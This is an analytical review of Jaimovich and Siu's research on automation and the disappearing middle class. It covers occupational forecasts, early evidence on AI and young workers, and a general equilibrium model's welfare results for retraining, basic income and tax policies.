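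Jaimovich and Siu prefer to illustrate the future with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2018 to 2028. The Bureau expected fewer secretaries but rapid growth in several related occupations, which Jaimovich and Siu describe as middle-wage office support jobs that do not require a bachelor's degree. They call this split a "tale of two middles", a phrase they borrow from the economist Harry Holzer.

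| Occupation | Projected change in employment, 2018–2028 (percent) | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation (percent) | Group in Jaimovich and Siu's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | −7 | 96 (excluding legal, medical and executive secretaries) | Routine cognitive |
| Medical records and health information technicians | +11 | 91 | Non-routine cognitive |
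| Paralegals and legal assistants | +12 | 94 | Non-routine cognitive |
| Medical assistants | +23 | 30 | Non-routine manual |

Frey and Osborne gave secretaries, paralegals and medical records technicians almost the same score, but the Bureau expected employment to fall for secretaries and grow for the other two. The two kinds of forecast measure different things, and only the employment projections account for growing demand. However, as Frey and Osborne pointed out about an earlier edition, the Bureau bases its projections on past staffing patterns and normal technological progress. A sudden advance can therefore make them too optimistic.

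Paralegals are probably the most vulnerable of the three growing occupations. In 2013, Frey and Osborne described software that had analyzed and sorted more than 570,000 documents in two days. The Bureau made its projection before companies released language models that can also summarize and draft such documents.

The last column shows a problem with Jaimovich and Siu's definitions. Earlier in the review, they equate middle-class jobs with routine occupations, but none of the three growing occupations is routine under the official categories they use. A count of routine jobs would therefore include the loss of secretaries but leave out the middle-wage jobs that may replace them.

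### Human interaction and judgment

Jaimovich and Siu expected people to keep an advantage over machines in dealing with other people. They cited research showing that occupations with a lot of social interaction had grown disproportionately in recent decades, and their own work with Matias Cortes showing that the pay for social skills had risen significantly since 1980. They also thought the need for discretion had so far protected jobs such as a physician's.

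These findings cover a period when computers could not hold a normal conversation. In 2013, Frey and Osborne noted that even the best chat programs failed to convince the judges of an annual competition that they were human. Chatbots can now hold long, fluent conversations, so evidence from earlier decades is a weaker guide to the future.

AI has also advanced quickly in work that requires judgment. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians as an example of people whose creative work made them hard to replace. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, by solving five of the six problems.

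Solving assigned problems is only one of a mathematician's tasks, so this result fits Jaimovich and Siu's view that machines take over a job one task at a time. It does not support the idea that jobs requiring judgment cannot be automated.

Jobs that involve human interaction differ widely, and forecasters recognized this before the recent advances. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99 percent probability of automation because the job needs little social intelligence, even though it involves talking to people. Among the experts that Stephany and Lorenz surveyed in 2017 and 2018, 90 percent expected machines to take over a significant part of the work of contact-center clerks. Only 7 percent expected this for primary school teachers and 3 percent for child care workers.

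The nurses Jaimovich and Siu discuss may well be safer than other workers whose jobs involve conversation, but part of the reason may be what patients want. Arntz and colleagues suggest that nursing and care of the elderly may remain labor-intensive because people prefer human care, even if robots can help. Better AI does not directly refute this.

### Early evidence on AI and employment

One early sign of an effect on jobs appears among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study employment since generative AI came into wide use. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had declined in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew.

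This resembles the earlier decline of routine work, which came mostly from fewer people entering those jobs. If employers respond to AI in the same way, total employment could look stable for some time while young people find it harder to get a first job.

The cause is still uncertain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, but employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer young people in these particular occupations, such as having hired heavily during the pandemic.

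## What the authors' model says about retraining, basic income and taxes

Jaimovich and Siu want an economic model because a policy can affect people it is not aimed at. A retraining program can change wages for people who never enroll, and the taxes that pay for it can change how much other people work. Economists trace these effects with a general equilibrium model, in which wages, employment, investment and taxes adjust to one another.

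Earlier models of automation left out things that matter for policy. In a simple model from Autor, Katz and Kearney's 2006 paper, automation moves low-skilled people from routine jobs to service jobs, but everybody works, so nobody can leave the labor force. The model also takes the pace of automation as given, so it cannot show what a tax on robots would do.

In models by Maya Eden and Paul Gaggl (2018) and Christian vom Lehn (2019), firms choose how much automation capital to buy. This capital consists of machines, equipment and software that can replace labor in routine occupations. But in these models, all workers belong to one large family that shares its gains equally. No one loses from automation, so economists can't use the models to study policies for helping people who do.

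Jaimovich and Siu worked with Itay Saporta-Eksten and Yaniv Yedid-Levi to build a model in which automation makes some people worse off. The 2019 review draws on an early version. The four economists changed the model substantially before *The macroeconomics of automation* appeared in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2021, and some of the policy results changed too.

### How the model works

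*The macroeconomics of automation* models high-skilled workers as identical. They always work in non-routine cognitive jobs, choose their hours, save, and own every firm. Low-skilled people own nothing and spend whatever they receive. Each has separate levels of ability for routine and service work, and chooses between a routine job, a service job and non-participation (neither working nor looking for work). Non-participants receive a fixed payment from the government.

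Jaimovich (2020), in *Disappearing middle class*, a paper for general readers, illustrates the choice with someone who can type 1,000 words or clean five rooms in an hour. If typing pays 2 cents a word and cleaning pays $3 a room, this person can earn $20 an hour as a secretary or $15 as a janitor, and becomes a secretary. If software lowers the price of typing to 1.4 cents a word, secretarial work pays $14 an hour and cleaning becomes the better choice. Someone who is slow at both may do better on the government payment.

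Firms combine three kinds of labor with two kinds of capital:

B = (A^ν + R^ν)^(1/ν)

Y = K^γ · M^(ψ(1−γ)) · ((1−α)·C^ς + α·B^ς)^((1−ψ)(1−γ)/ς)

A is automation capital and R is routine labor. Together they make B, the total routine work done by machines and people. Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, M is service labor and C is high-skilled labor. The parameters γ, ψ and α set the weight of each input, while ν and ς set how easily firms can replace one input with another.

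The parameter ν measures how easily firms can substitute machines for routine workers. A value of 1 would make the two perfect substitutes, and the economists set it at 0.47. At that value, if machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to routine workers, firms raise the ratio of machines to routine workers by about 1.9 percent, which is 1/(1 − 0.47).

The parameter ς describes how easily firms can substitute between high-skilled labor and routine work of either kind. Its value is −2.1, so a 1 percent change in their relative price changes the ratio of the two by only about 0.3 percent. High-skilled workers and machines are therefore complements, which means a firm that buys more machines also wants more high-skilled labor. The economists chose both values to fit American data from 1989 to 2017.

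In the model, the government cannot borrow. It taxes low-skilled workers' wages at 13.7 percent, high-skilled workers' wages at 26.7 percent and profits at 36 percent. High-skilled workers pay for every new policy through a higher tax on their wages, and they respond by working less. This makes low-skilled workers less productive, because they have less high-skilled labor to work with.

### Who gains and who loses from cheaper automation

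To simulate automation, the economists cut the price of automation capital in their model by as much as it fell between 1989 and 2017. They report the results as consumption-equivalent welfare, the percentage change in lifetime consumption that would help or hurt a person as much as the simulated change does.

| Group | Change in welfare (percent) |
|---|---|
| High-skilled workers | +27 |
| People already in service jobs | +3 |
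| People who move from routine to service jobs | −3.4 |
| People who move from routine jobs to non-participation | −4.8 |
| People who stay in routine jobs | −9.4 |

The people who keep their routine jobs lose the most because pay for a given amount of routine ability falls by the same percentage for everyone, and people leave only if they would lose less by doing so. Those who stay have no alternative good enough to limit their loss.

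Losing a job is often worse in reality than in the 2021 model, where anyone who wants a job gets one immediately. A laid-off clerk in the model never spends months looking for work.

The 27 percent gain also depends on strong assumptions, including that high-skilled workers own all the firms and so collect all the profits from automation. The economists defend this with survey data in which the median household headed by a college graduate had more than four times the wealth of one headed by a high school graduate. But other households still have some wealth, and the economists accept that their assumption may exaggerate the welfare effects.

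The gain also requires high-skilled work to remain a complement to automation capital. Jaimovich noted in 2020 that people had begun to discuss automation in occupations once thought immune to it. If AI replaces a large part of what professionals do, a model fitted to the computers and robots of 1989 to 2017 will probably overstate those workers' gains. Models of this type have already become less accurate when conditions changed. Jaimovich and Siu report that the basic version of vom Lehn's model, which was set to match the 1980s and 1990s, predicted more polarization after 2000 than occurred.

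### The retraining calculation in the 2019 review

The policy experiment that Jaimovich and Siu describe most fully is a large retraining program for people whom automation has pushed out of the labor force. It improves their skills for service jobs. The economists expanded the program until labor force participation returned to its level before the late 1980s. GDP rose by about 1 percent, and the trainees made up 3 percent of the population. Dividing one by the other gives the gain per trainee:

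1 percent of GDP / 3 percent of the population = one third of GDP per person

Jaimovich and Siu conclude that the retraining program pays for itself if it costs less per trainee than about a third of GDP per person. American GDP per person was about $60,000 in 2017, so the limit would be about $20,000.

The $20,000 limit appears to compare a lasting yearly gain with the one-time cost of a course. The 1 percent is the difference between two long-run states of the economy, with and without the program, so it recurs every year for as long as the new skills last. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a gain of $20,000 a year is worth about $160,000 today if it lasts ten years, and $500,000 if it lasts forever. The $20,000 limit would be right only if the gain disappeared after a year or the government had to retrain the same people every year.

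The test is much too strict in that respect but too lenient in another, because in the early version everyone who took the course went on to work.

The 2021 version treats retraining more realistically. All non-participants take the training. The cost per trainee is 14.5 percent of GDP per person, and the total is 3.4 percent of one year's GDP. Only about 6 percent of trainees then take a job, and GDP rises by 0.72 percent. The program would fail under the review's rule because its total cost exceeds that gain. But if the gain lasts, the extra output covers the cost in about five years, ignoring interest and the time the economy takes to adjust.

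### Five policies with the same budget

*The macroeconomics of automation* compares this program with four others. The economists gave all five the same total budget, so a policy that pays out every year gets only about 0.13 percent of GDP a year. The GDP figures below compare long-run states, while the welfare figures also include the years of adjustment.

| Policy | GDP (percent) | Average welfare (percent) | Group that loses most (percent) |
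|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining non-participants for service jobs | +0.72 | +0.06 | Service workers, −2.3 |
| Retraining routine workers for high-skilled jobs | +0.44 | +0.14 | High-skilled workers, −1.1 |
| Lower taxes on low-skilled workers | 0.00 | +0.10 | High-skilled workers, −0.4 |
| Universal basic income | −0.24 | +0.17 | High-skilled workers, −0.5 |
| Higher payments to non-participants | −0.46 | +0.33 | High-skilled workers, −1.3 |

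The table lists the policies by their effect on GDP. Ranking them by average welfare almost reverses the order, with higher payments to non-participants first and retraining for non-participants last.

GDP and average welfare rank the policies differently because GDP counts a dollar the same whoever receives it and ignores the free time people give up when they take a job. Average welfare is an average of percentage changes, so a dollar counts for more when it goes to a poor person. An extra $100 is 1 percent of a $10,000 income but only 0.1 percent of a $100,000 income. Non-participants in the model live on about a quarter of the average wage, so even small payments to them noticeably raise average welfare. Choosing between the two rankings is partly a value judgment.

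Non-participants who retrain and move into service jobs gain 5.7 percent, but they compete with people who already do that work. The wage for a given amount of service ability falls by 2.2 percent, and about one service worker leaves the labor force for every six people who enter service jobs from outside it. Low-skilled people lose about 0.4 percent on average when each group's result is weighted by its size. The overall average is positive only because high-skilled workers gain 1.1 percent, partly from paying less tax to support non-participants. This is a poor result for a program meant to help the victims of automation. Jaimovich and Siu warned in the review that retraining would hurt some low-skilled workers, but they gave no figure.

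**Retraining routine workers.** This program gives the most able routine workers something like a four-year college education. Each student's training costs about twice GDP per person, and the economists assume that only 29 percent of students end up in a high-skilled job. The same budget therefore trains one fifteenth as many people. Even so, low-skilled people gain about 0.7 percent on average, because the remaining routine workers have fewer competitors and more high-skilled colleagues. Existing high-skilled workers lose because they face new competition and pay for the program. Of the two policies that raise GDP, this one does much more for the people automation has hurt.

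The basic income in this test is only 0.13 percent of GDP per person, or roughly $80 a year. Supporters of the basic income proposal that Swiss voters rejected in 2016 had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult. The 2021 results are therefore weak evidence about a basic income that people could live on.

Jaimovich reports that in an earlier version of the model, a larger payment of about $420 a month reduced output by almost 10 percent. That payment was about 65 times as large and the loss of output about 40 times as large, so the two results are closer than they look. In both versions, the loss comes mainly from high-skilled workers, who work less when their taxes rise. The effect on participation is less clear, since the 2019 review describes it as small, while Jaimovich's paper, published a few months later, describes a significant fall.

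**Payments and tax cuts.** Higher payments to people outside the labor force help the poorest most, raising the welfare of those who stay out of work by 2.3 percent. They also draw people out of the labor force, which makes routine labor scarcer and more expensive, so firms buy slightly more automation capital. The tax cut lowers the rate on low-skilled workers from 13.7 to about 13 percent. It encourages people to work and costs high-skilled workers the least, but it gives nothing to people who remain outside the labor force.

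The published comparison omits a robot tax and more generous unemployment insurance, both part of the earlier discussion. Jaimovich and Siu had criticized older models for being unable to assess a robot tax. The 2021 model cannot represent unemployment insurance because it has no unemployment. The 2019 review listed more generous insurance among the measures that most raised the likelihood of working, but according to Jaimovich, it raised unemployment about as much as it raised participation, leaving output essentially unchanged.

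### Whether retraining works in practice

The retraining results depend on how much people learn and how long the benefit lasts. For both, the four economists relied on Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that provides retraining and other benefits to workers hurt by foreign trade. Because admission to the program was nearly random, Hyman could compare participants with similar workers who did not get in. *The macroeconomics of automation* reports that participants earned $10,256 a year more, or about 44 percent. About two thirds of that gain came from spending more time employed, and the rest implied a 14.4 percent rise in productivity.

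In the main experiment, the 14.4 percent gain is permanent, and people in the model live forever. But Hyman's estimates suggest that the benefit fades by about 15 percent a year, which would leave less than half of it after five years. When the economists included this fading, retraining non-participants lowered average welfare by 0.16 percent instead of raising it by 0.06 percent, and retraining routine workers lowered it by 0.13 percent instead of raising it by 0.14 percent. The second result is less worrying because a four-year degree probably keeps its value longer than a short course. The case for retraining non-participants is weak unless someone finds training whose benefits last.

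Hyman also studied people who had recently held jobs. Many non-participants have been out of work for years, and they may learn less from a course or have more trouble finding a job afterward. However, Jaimovich and Siu cite a 2018 review by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber of many program evaluations. It found that training had small effects on employment at first and positive ones only in the long run, with larger effects for the long-term unemployed. That group is the closest to the people in the model, although its members are still looking for work and non-participants are not.

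A program that works for a few thousand people may not work for several million. Jaimovich and Siu say that nobody knows whether training on the scale of their experiment is feasible, or what it should consist of. The United States would also have to build much of the system to deliver that training. Paul Osterman, in a conference paper on adult training that Brookings summarizes, describes a "cafeteria approach" of community colleges, online courses, apprenticeships and other programs, with no coherent path through them.

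The model's larger retraining program prepares people for low-wage service jobs, which would put them back to work but not in the middle of the wage distribution. Growth in service work has also stalled, so these jobs may not absorb many more people. The model can't be used to test training for medical assistants or paralegals, because its only middle-wage jobs are routine ones. Jaimovich and Siu also acknowledge that these models fix the set of tasks in the economy, whereas new technology creates new ones.

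### Research first, or policy now

Jaimovich and Siu recommend no particular program. They call in general terms for new education and training policies, and for research to identify training that works on a large scale. They also want better models for judging policy and studies of how people acquire interpersonal skills, which they expect to remain valuable. Jaimovich writes that no single "magic bullet" would make everyone better off.

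The conference discussant wanted more. In the comments that Brookings published, the discussant accepts that retraining looks promising but notes that existing training for displaced workers has had limited success. The proposals include:

- lifelong learning accounts, which would pay for new skills when workers face displacement
- wage insurance for people who can find new work only at much lower pay
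- subsidies for employers who train workers about to lose their jobs
- higher taxes on employers who displace workers, but not on robots or AI as such
- a stronger voice for workers in how employers introduce new technology

The proposal on worker voice deals with a choice the model leaves out. In the model, firms simply buy machines when the price falls far enough. The discussant points out that real employers can automate in many ways, and that workers' influence can affect whether a firm retrains people or dismisses them.

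Wage insurance would help workers whose losses are easy to identify. People who keep routine jobs at lower pay lose the most in the model, but they would receive nothing because they have not been displaced. Wage insurance would also miss the many young people who never get a routine job.

The discussant gives no estimates of what these measures would cost or achieve, so the list does not show that Jaimovich and Siu were wrong to hold back. But a government could first try learning accounts or training subsidies in a few places, which would provide some of the evidence that Jaimovich and Siu ask for.
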